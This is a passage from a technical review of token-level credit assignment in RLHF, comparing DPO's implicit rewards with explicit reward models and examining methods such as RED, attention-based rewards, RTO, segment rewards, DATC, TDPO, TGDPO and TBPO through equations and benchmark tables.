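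None of these studies measured how often the largest credits fall on tokens that people had marked as decisive.

### The same data, two kinds of reward

More evidence exists on the sum of the token credits than on the individual credits. For a complete response, this sum is DPO's implicit reward, which researchers can compare with the score of an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. The sum can be right even when the token credits are poor, but if a harmless change of wording makes it wrong, the credits can't reflect what makes a response good.

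Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit rewards in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

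The difference also appeared in training. Lin and colleagues let a model write new responses, labeled them with either explicit or implicit rewards, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards, but only to 11.1% with implicit ones.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to explain the gap. It is puzzling because the two kinds of reward can share a starting model, data and loss. They differ only in whether the score comes from the model's internal representation of the finished response or from the probabilities of its tokens.

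#### Judging without being able to write

One possible explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them, which is harder than learning only to recognize them. Swamy and colleagues make a similar argument about why DPO often does worse than training with a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognize correct responses without learning to write them. To score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, an implicit reward model needs to raise the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could judge answers perfectly and still produce a correct one less than once in a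 billion attempts.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is believed to be hard in general. Researchers trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward was higher for it 98.0% of the time. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write them.

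This rules out the difficulty of writing as a general reason for poor ranking. It doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' claim about the final language models, which do have to write, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty may still matter there.

#### Learning words instead of meanings

Their explanation is that implicit rewards rely more on the particular tokens in a response. Suppose that every response is one token long and that training teaches a model to prefer "yes" to "no" after a certain prompt. If the internal representations stay fixed, DPO raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no" and leaves all other logits unchanged. The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" may change, but only by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal and can't be used to rank one above the other.

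An explicit reward model instead learns which direction in its representations separates "yes" from "no". If the representation of "sure" lies on the same side as that of "yes", "sure" gets the higher score even if it never appeared in the training data. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward is right exactly half the time on tokens absent from training, while the explicit reward can do as well as the representations allow.

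With longer responses, estimates of each token's worth can be worse than guesses. The next-word probabilities after each prefix add up to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from others that would fit in the same place, including its synonyms. Training can therefore lower the reward for paraphrases of good responses and raise it for paraphrases of bad ones.

In a controlled experiment, researchers asked four small models whether they agreed with a statement, and trained them to favor four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit rewards remained 100% accurate, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%, meaning that they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

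#### Six models on ordinary data

The larger experiments used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each on general chat from UltraFeedback and, separately, on mathematics from a dataset called RewardMATH. For the chat setting, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

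| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

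Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards rely on superficial cues in the tokens. Their strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where the implicit reward's accuracy drops from near-perfect to chance on a second set of problems. That set may differ from the first in more than wording, though.

The chat results are less clear. Explicit rewards were more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but they lost more accuracy when the wording changed (8.7 points against 4.4). The gap between the two kinds of reward was wider on ordinary test examples (10.6 points) than on reworded ones (6.3 points). Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap on ordinary examples to wording, because new examples resemble the training data more in meaning than in phrasing. Lin and colleagues had found no such gap on familiar data, perhaps because they chose training settings separately for each kind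 of reward.

Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the gap. An implicit reward depends on the model's representations at every token, so they trained explicit reward models that used all of those representations. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither factor explained the gap.

The conclusion has a limit, because implicit rewards trained on chat data were about 10 points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues had found the reverse when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. Razin and colleagues leave open when implicit rewards generalize better and why.

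The paraphrase experiment is the most worrying result for token credits. The models had learned to prefer agreement in four phrasings, and their credits for those phrasings added up correctly. But they gave the opposite verdict when the same meaning was phrased in new ways, so a high credit on a word of agreement could not have meant that the model had learned to prefer agreement regardless of phrasing.

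## How are response-level labels turned into token-level rewards?

Token credits can be wrong for individual tokens and still be safe to train on, as long as they add up to the right total. Several methods make use of this by dividing the score for a whole response among its tokens. They give the resulting dense reward to a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, which would otherwise receive the whole score at the last token.

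### Does the total stay the same?

Write $\hat r_t$ for the new reward of token $t$ and $r(x,y)$ for the original score. A redistribution keeps the best policy if, for every complete response,

$$\sum_t \hat r_t = r(x,y)+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ may depend on the prompt but not on the response. Every policy's expected return on that prompt then shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same, with or without a KL penalty. Potential-based shaping meets this condition.

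A method can fail the test by adding a second score, which gives the model a new objective, or by scaling the total. Doubling every response's reward while the KL penalty stays fixed has the same effect as halving the penalty. In the two-token language with $\beta=1$, the best policy writes aa 53% of the time with the original rewards and 78% of the time with doubled rewards.

Shaping leaves every token's true advantage unchanged, so with a perfect value network it wouldn't change PPO's average update. A dense reward can therefore help only by reducing noise or the effect of the value network's errors. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the final score has a direct weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier, and the rest depends on the value network. A reward closer to the token reduces that dependence.

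Developers can also reduce it by setting λ to 1, which gave PPO its highest reward in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. A PPO baseline that loses to a dense reward might therefore have improved with a different λ too.

### Differences between prefix scores

An explicit reward model can score a prefix as well as a complete response. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, reward each token by how much it changes that score:

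$$\hat r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t-1}).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the prompt about Australia's capital a score of 0.3 on its own, and the response has three tokens:

| Token | Score before | Score after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| End of sequence | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Each intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes:

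$$(0.1-0.3)+(0.9-0.1)+(0.8-0.9)=0.8-0.3=0.5.$$

The total is the response's score minus the prompt's score. Every response to the prompt loses the same 0.3, so RED passes the test. It also needs no extra training, because one pass of the reward model over the response gives all the prefix scores.

Rashid and colleagues proved that response-level labels don't determine prefix scores, so the rewards may not go to the right tokens. For example, if a model's score stayed at zero until the last token, RED would reproduce the usual final reward.

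Li and colleagues compared PPO with and without RED on three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For question answering, they used Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked the responses. The table gives each trained model's average score from the reward model and its win rate minus its loss rate against its fine-tuned starting point, as judged by GPT-4 (in percentage points).

| Base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 lead, PPO | GPT-4 lead, RED |
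|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

RED raised the reward in all three cases, but only the oldest model gained much in GPT-4's evaluation. The PPO baseline for that model looks weak. DPO reached a reward of 1.94, compared with 1.46 for PPO, although PPO was trained to maximize this reward and DPO never used it. Both PPO and RED used λ = 0.95.

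Direct comparisons favor RED more clearly. With Llama 3, GPT-4 preferred RED's answer 41% of the time and PPO's 29%. In a small human evaluation, 20 people answered ten questions each and chose RED's answers 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5%.

Two further experiments suggest that the gain doesn't come from placing rewards precisely. In one, the researchers added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still did better than ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation between the rewards. In the other, they spread the prompt's score evenly over the response, so that the total equaled the original score. This doesn't change the best policy, yet the reward on LLaMA fell from 3.48 to 2.77. A sizable difference can evidently come from chance or from details that are harmless in theory.

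Li and colleagues also showed examples of the token rewards to 20 people, who judged 97% of the examples reasonable. The study had no control with shuffled rewards, so we don't know how many shuffled examples they would also have judged reasonable.

### Spreading the score by attention

A reward model based on the transformer architecture computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the representation of the last one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide the final score. They take the weights from the model's last layer, average them over its parallel attention units, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. With $\alpha_t$ for the weight of token $t$, the reward is

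$$\hat r_t=m\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y)+\begin{cases}(1-m)\,r(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{at every other token.}\end{cases}$$

The setting $m$ controls how much of the score moves away from the last token. The total is $r(x,y)$ for any $m$, so the method passes the test. (The paper also gives a version that adds the attention rewards on top of the full final score, which doubles the total. Its experiments kept the total constant.)

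The paper's proof that the best policy is preserved relies on potential-based shaping, but the method doesn't quite meet the conditions for it. The proposed potential is the share of attention accumulated so far multiplied by the final score, so it depends on how the response will end and isn't zero once the response is complete. The conclusion still holds because each response's total reward is unchanged. However, the dependence on later text can still distort PPO's updates, because PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward.

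Suppose two responses differ only in their last token and score 1 and 0.8. The last token receives 30% of the attention in the first and 50% in the second. At $m=1$, the last token's reward is 0.3 in the better response and 0.4 in the worse one, so the update for that token favors the worse response. The rest of each response's reward goes to earlier tokens, where it can't influence the choice of the last one. In this example, the better response's last token gets the higher reward whenever $m$ is below two thirds.

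Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score, and a mistake in a good response gets a positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this. The sign is also partly arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, but it could turn every token reward in a response from positive to negative. RED's differences don't have this problem if the same constant applies to prefixes.

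The experiments included a useful control that spreads the score evenly over the tokens. The average reward during training was:

| Task and model | Score at the end | Even spread | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

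Attention clearly helped with film reviews, which involved the smallest model and the simplest task. For summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. For dialogue, spreading the reward evenly, which uses no information about which tokens mattered, achieved 86% of the gain. These figures are averages over all of training, so a method can score higher by learning faster even if its final policy is no better.

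An automated judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the PPO model 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the model trained with evenly spread rewards. When they forced the film reviews to be longer, PPO with a single final reward failed more often, while training remained stable with all the dense rewards. The PPO runs that succeeded did about as well as those on short reviews. They didn't search extensively for better settings, so tuning might have prevented some failures.

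*SCAR* (2025) criticizes attention weights as a heuristic that may not measure a token's contribution. It instead uses Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The Shapley value of a piece of text is the change in score from adding it, averaged over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. These values always add up to the score of the full response minus the score with no pieces present. If the score with no pieces depends only on the prompt, this method also passes the test.

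### DPO's credits as rewards for PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use a DPO model's token credits as rewards in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a model with DPO and freeze it. PPO then trains a second model, $\pi$, with the token reward

$$\hat r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

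plus $\beta_3$ times the score of an explicit reward model at the last token. The second term is the usual penalty for leaving the reference model.

Leaving out that penalty, the rewards of a response add up to

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta_3\,r(x,y).$$

RTO therefore fails the test, because the total includes DPO's implicit reward as well as the explicit score. The best policy for this total is

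$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}e^{\beta_3 r(x,y)/\beta_2}.$$

If $\beta_1=\beta_2$ and there is no explicit score, this is the DPO model itself, so PPO could at best recover the model that supplied the rewards. To get a different result, RTO has to weight the DPO credits differently or add the explicit score.

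#### Moving the same reward to different places

Of these studies, Zhong and colleagues ran the most informative test of reward placement. They kept RTO's total reward the same but moved it either to the end of each sentence or entirely to the last token. In another variant, they kept the DPO credit on each token and subtracted the sum of those credits at the last token. The total reward then equals the explicit score, so it has the same best policy as that score alone.

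All the models started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and were trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in percent on two chat benchmarks with automated judges. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length and the Arena-Hard figures for style, which reduces the advantage of long answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
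| PPO, explicit score at the last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO's total at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO's total at the ends of sentences | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, reward at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| DPO credits subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The three RTO rows have the same best policy, but scores rise as the rewards become denser. In the last row, restoring the explicit score as the total made little difference, so RTO doesn't depend on its changed objective. These results are good evidence that reward placement affects how well PPO learns, at least with settings chosen for dense rewards.

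The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled because the methods differed in their total rewards as well as in how they placed those rewards across tokens. PPO used an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas RTO combined a 1-billion-parameter explicit reward model with an 8-billion-parameter DPO model.

#### Does token-level reward need less data?

Zhong and colleagues also claim that the token-level formulation needs far less data than the bandit formulation. In their Proposition 3.2, a learner searches for the response that has the highest probability under a strong language model $\pi^*$. Each response has $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $A$. After proposing a response, the learner receives either its total log probability or the log probability of each token.

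A learner that sees only total rewards may have to try all $A^H$ responses, but token rewards let it discard many at once. A prefix that is very improbable under $\pi^*$ can't begin a probable response, because adding tokens never raises the probability. If the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under $\pi^*$, the learner needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ trials. With $A=2$ possible tokens, $H=20$ positions and $\xi=3$, it needs at most 16 trials instead of about a million.

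The result is correct, but the saving comes from the information in the rewards and not from treating tokens as actions. If the token-level learner received zero reward at every token except the last, it would have no advantage over the bandit learner. Instead, it receives the exact log probabilities of an ideal model. Response-level labels don't supply those, so a DPO model has to estimate its credits from the same labels that train an explicit reward model. The comparison also assumes that a learner must try every response, but a language model can generalize to responses it has never tried.

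A second theorem in the paper, which starts from response-level labels, shows that a version of RTO can find a nearly optimal policy if rewards are linear in known features and the data cover good responses. The theorem doesn't compare this version with a bandit method.

RTO matched PPO's final AlpacaEval 2 result with about one eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO leveled off. This is a practical advantage over that PPO baseline, but the two methods used different reward models, so the result doesn't measure how much data placing rewards on more tokens saves.

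### Rewards for short segments

A token may be only a fragment of a word, and its contribution often depends on what follows. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns rewards to short segments of text. It starts a new segment wherever the fine-tuned model's next-token prediction is very uncertain, assuming that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning.

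Their reward model scores each segment, and training on response-level labels uses the average:

$$\mathrm{score}(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is now a segment and $T$ is the number of segments. PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, not the average. The method therefore fails the test, in a way that depends on length. Suppose one response has 10 segments with an average reward of 0.6, and another has 20 with an average of 0.4. The reward model trained on people's choices favors the first, but PPO favors the second because its sum is 8 instead of 6.

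Normalization reduces this problem. Before running PPO, Yin and colleagues estimate the mean and spread of rewards at each relative position in a response. They subtract the mean from each segment's reward and divide by the spread. A longer response then gains nothing from extra segments of average quality, but still gains from better ones. Finally, the method divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens, which leaves the sum unchanged.

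The main experiment trained a separate reward model for each unit of text and used it to train Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Win rates are in percent and come from automated judges:

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.9 | 14.4 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 29.1 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
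| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.9 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.5 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 1,940 | 27.2 |

Segment rewards did best on all three win rates. Sentence rewards beat whole-response rewards on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate but did worse after adjustment for length, so their apparent gain may come from longer answers. Token rewards did slightly better than whole-response rewards on the length-adjusted win rate and worse on the other two. Segment rewards also ranked first, token rewards second and whole-response rewards third on the length-adjusted win rate for two other starting models, one of them an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

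The segment method's lead over other units is smaller than the effect of normalization. Without normalization, its adjusted win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, well below the 27.1% for whole-response rewards. Leaving a segment's whole reward at one token, instead of dividing it, kept the total the same, but responses grew to 2,666 characters. The adjusted win rate fell to 26.0%, while the Arena-Hard win rate, which wasn't adjusted for length, rose to 39.1%. A judge that favors long answers could therefore change which of these two versions looks better.

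Averaging the segment model's scores into a single reward for the whole response gave an adjusted win rate of 27.2%, almost the same as an ordinary reward model's. The segment model therefore didn't seem to judge whole responses better, and it helped only when PPO received its rewards segment by segment. When an ordinary reward model scored the segments instead, responses shrank to 691 characters and the win rate fell to 14.4%, consistent with the warning that such a model's scores for unfinished text are unreliable.

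### Implicit process rewards

In mathematics, a label often says whether a single solution is correct instead of which of two is better. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trains a model's implicit reward, $\hat r(y)$, to predict that outcome. With $o=1$ for a correct solution and $o=0$ for an incorrect one, its cross-entropy version minimizes

$$-o\log\sigma(\hat r(y))-(1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r(y))\big).$$

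The reward for a step is the part of $\hat r(y)$ that comes from the step's tokens, so the step rewards add up to the learned outcome score. A score of zero predicts a 50% chance that the solution is correct, which comparisons can't establish, so typical scores can differ between prompts.

On the mathematics benchmark MATH, this model outperformed the baselines and had a better trade-off between accuracy and development cost, which was especially good for the cross-entropy version. Adding more responses per problem helped more than adding more problems. Adding step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset didn't improve the model further, perhaps because the outcomes already contained the useful information or because those labels were too noisy. The results don't show that the steps with low rewards are the ones with mistakes.

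PRIME (*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*; Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses implicit process rewards in reinforcement learning, and Zhong and colleagues list it as a successor to RTO. Training on implicit rewards alone preserves the learned outcome score. Adding them to a checker's result changes the objective, unless the developer subtracts their sum at the end, as in the last variant of RTO. This difference could matter in mathematics, where the checker is usually more reliable than a learned score.

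*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for methods that infer step rewards without step labels. One of them, FreePRM, gives each step a provisional label based on whether the final answer is correct. This procedure alone doesn't ensure that the step rewards add up to the outcome score, so a developer would have to check the total separately.

### Credit from the reward model's gradients

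GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu et al., October 2026) proposes varying it from token to token. Its method, DATC, estimates how the reward model's score would change if the policy made each sampled token more probable.

To estimate this, DATC computes the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's input at each position. The gradient gives an approximate score for every other token that could stand there. Let $p(b)$ be the policy's probability for a candidate token $b$, and $C(b)$ its estimated score minus the average over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The credit for the token $a$ that the policy actually wrote is

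$$d_t=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p(a)\,C(a)-\sum_b p(b)^2\,C(b)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is here the scale that GRPO uses to normalize rewards. Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" are equally probable, with $C$ values of 1 and −1, and $\sigma=1$. Writing "Canberra" then has a credit of 0.5 and writing "Sydney" −0.5. If the policy is nearly certain of its token, the credit is close to zero, because there is little probability left to move.

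DATC converts the credits into weights and multiplies the response's advantage $A$ by them:

$$\tilde A_t=A\,w_t,\qquad w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. For three tokens with $A=1$ and values of $d_t/\tau$ of 0, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.64, 1.73 and 0.64. Tokens that appear to raise the score get more of the reinforcement in a good response, and tokens that appear to lower it get more of the suppression in a bad one. The main experiments limit weights to between 0.25 and 4, so a mistake in a good response still gets some reinforcement.

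The weights average 1, so DATC preserves the sum of the advantages. This is weaker than preserving the sum of the rewards, and it doesn't guarantee the same best policy. Unequal weights can also stop GRPO's undeserved credits from averaging to zero. In the two-token language, the coin-tossing model's opening *a* had credits of +1 in *aa* and −1 in *ab*. If its weight is 0.5 in *aa* and 1.5 in *ab*, its average credit falls from 0 to −0.5, and training discourages *a* even though the best response starts with it.

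Hu and colleagues instead prove that a small update using DATC's weights increases the estimated reward at least as much as one using equal weights. They assume that each position's probabilities can change independently and that the gradient predicts the score correctly. These assumptions may not hold in practice, because real models share parameters between positions and replacing one word with another isn't a small change to the input.

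The experiments used two model families, each trained from both a fine-tuned base model and an official instruction-tuned model. DATC's figures are averages over three runs.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
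| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The gain was large for the Qwen base model but smaller than the variation between runs for the instruction-tuned Qwen model. These AlpacaEval win rates aren't adjusted for length, but longer answers probably don't explain the Llama base model's gain, because DATC's responses averaged 498 tokens near the end of training, compared with 605 for GRPO's. The extra computation increased GPU time by 6% to 9%.

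Hu and colleagues also tested DATC with a control that RED's study of token rewards lacked, shuffling the weights within each response. The Qwen base model's AlpacaEval win rate fell to 32.6%, below that of ordinary GRPO, so unequal weights were not enough; they had to be on particular tokens. RED, by contrast, tolerated random noise in its rewards, although noise leaves some of the original placement intact and shuffling removes nearly all of it.

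### What happened when other teams reran the methods

RED and DATC each reran an earlier method as a baseline, and in both papers the earlier method did worse than training without token-level credit. The table gives the average score from the reward model used in training.

| Method rerun | Base model | No token-level credit | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, by Li and colleagues | LLaMA | 1.46 (PPO) | −0.43 | 3.48 (RED) |
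| Attention, by Li and colleagues | Llama 3 | 3.97 (PPO) | 2.48 | 5.63 (RED) |
| RED, by Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 10.87 (GRPO) | 6.14 | 13.35 (DATC) |

With Llama 3, the model trained with attention-based credit ended slightly below the fine-tuned model it started from. With Qwen3-14B, RED's AlpacaEval win rate was 13%, compared with 37% for GRPO.

Neither attention-based credit nor RED reproduced its advantage when another team reran it, but this doesn't prove that the methods are useless. A team has more reason to tune its own method than a competitor's, and the setting may not suit the older method. RED's largest gains came with PPO, whose value network can use rewards given partway through a response, while DATC's experiments used GRPO, which has no such network. The studies described here include no outside rerun of RTO, the segment method or DATC.

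At least two teams have found that PPO learns better from rewards spread through the response. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, token rewards beat whole-response rewards by 5.9 points in the study by Zhong and colleagues, which held the total reward constant, and by 0.8 to 3.1 points on the three models that Yin and colleagues trained. The second study used different reward models for token and whole-response rewards, so its smaller lead reflects both what those models learned and where PPO received the reward.

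## Does weighting tokens improve direct preference optimization?

Weighting tokens usually raises DPO's benchmark scores by a few points, at least in the papers that propose the weights. It is less clear that the weights reflect which tokens influenced people's choices. Some of the gain comes from more stable training, and even a mask that doesn't depend on the preference labels can raise scores.

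### The weight that all tokens share

For a chosen response $y^c$ and a rejected response $y^r$, DPO computes a margin $m$ and minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, where

$$m=\beta\Big[\sum_t a_t^c-\sum_t a_t^r\Big],\qquad a_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Since the reference model doesn't change, the chain rule gives

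$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^c\mid s_t^c)-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^r\mid s_t^r)\Big].$$

The loss depends on the tokens only through the margin $m$, so the same factor, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, multiplies every token's gradient. This factor is $0.5\beta$ when the margin is 0 and $0.12\beta$ when the margin is 2.

Equal weights don't produce equal changes, though. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, calculate that a token with probability $p$ has a gradient of total size $2(1-p)$ with respect to the model's logits. The size is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0.02 at 99%, so DPO already has little effect on tokens that the model is nearly certain to write.

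*TIS-DPO* (2024) argues that equal weights add noise, because even a winning response can contain poor tokens. Weighted versions of DPO replace $\sum_t a_t$ with $\sum_t w_t a_t$. This multiplies each token's gradient by its own $w_t$ and also changes the margin, which changes the factor that all the tokens share.

### Weights also change the target

In the two-token language, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives each token a probability of 0.5, DPO's best policy starts with `a` 60.7% of the time. If the first token has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, the best policy starts with `a` 70.4% of the time, because the first token's log ratios count for half as much and must be further apart to fit the same choices.

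A low weight therefore slows the first updates to a token, but it lets a fully trained policy move further from the reference model at that token because it weakens the penalty for doing so. Each token effectively has its own penalty, $\beta w_t$. The weighted loss matches an objective with these penalties exactly if the weight depends only on the prefix. If the weight also depends on the rest of the response, or on whether the response won, no single penalized objective matches the loss.

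### TDPO: a divergence at every prefix

TDPO (Token-level Direct Preference Optimization), from 2024, keeps the tokens' weights equal and adds a term to the score. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, restate its objective. At each prefix, the policy should favor tokens with a high advantage under the reference model, minus the usual KL penalty. This advantage compares a token with the reference model's average token, assuming that the reference model writes the rest. Solving for it gives the score of a response:

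$$\sum_t\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Over a complete response, these advantages add up to the return minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. TDPO therefore makes the same assumption about people's choices as DPO, but its target policy is different.

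In the two-token language, a second *a* follows an opening *a* 88% of the time under both methods, so its credit is 0.566 and that of the alternative, *b*, is −1.434. DPO has to raise the probability of the opening *a* to fit the remaining choices. In TDPO, the divergence at that prefix adds 0.434 to both credits, which become 1 and −1. All the choices now fit, so the opening stays at 50%. This makes sense if openings are valued by how the reference model would continue, since choosing tokens by coin toss averages 1 point after either opening.

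*TD-DPO* (2026) describes the divergence term as a way to limit the loss of diversity in a model's responses.

### TGDPO: credits from an earlier DPO model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train a model with ordinary DPO and then use its token credits $\hat r_t$ as weights for a second model:

$$w_t^c=1+\alpha\hat r_t,\qquad w_t^r=1-\alpha\hat r_t.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a token with a credit of 0.2 has a weight of 1.1 in a chosen response and 0.9 in a rejected one. These weights are reversed for a token with a credit of −0.2. A negative-credit token in a chosen response still has a positive weight, so the loss pushes its probability up, but less strongly. Zhu and colleagues write instead that training will make such a token less likely.

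TGDPO assumes that the choice between two responses depends on the sum of each response's token rewards. Its derivation leaves a term in the margin that depends on the token weights and, unlike $\beta\log Z(x)$ in DPO, doesn't cancel between the two responses. Zhu and colleagues drop this term because it doesn't depend on the policy being trained and so can't change which of two policies gives a pair the higher preference probability.

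That is true for one label, but dropping the term doesn't preserve the best policy when people's choices vary. Suppose a response should win 73% of the time, which requires a margin of 1, and the dropped term is 0.5. The weighted log ratios should then contribute the other 0.5, but without the term, training pushes them toward 1.

### TBPO: preferences between single tokens

Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), the method in *TokenRatio*, changes the assumption about people's choices. It applies a Bradley-Terry model at each position:

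$$P(y_t^c\succ y_t^r\mid s_t^c,s_t^r)=\sigma\big(S(s_t^c,y_t^c)-S(s_t^r,y_t^r)\big).$$

The score $S$ is the token's Q-value under the reference model in one version (TBPO-Q) and its advantage in the other (TBPO-A). The two tokens usually follow different prefixes, and one prefix may already be better than the other, so the loss includes a correction. TBPO-Q trains a small added network to estimate this correction, while TBPO-A estimates it from divergences between the policy and the reference model. Training averages the loss over positions, up to the length of the shorter response.

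Nguyen and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model reaches the same target policy as TDPO's objective, provided that the data follow this token-level model. Response-level labels are hard to reconcile with that condition. Nguyen and colleagues connect the two by multiplying the token probabilities to get the probability that the whole response wins. For ba against ab in the two-token language, the Q-values give ba's token a 50% chance in the first position and a 73% chance in the second. The products are 37% for ba and 13% for ab, which add up to 50%, although they should add up to 100% because one of the two must win.

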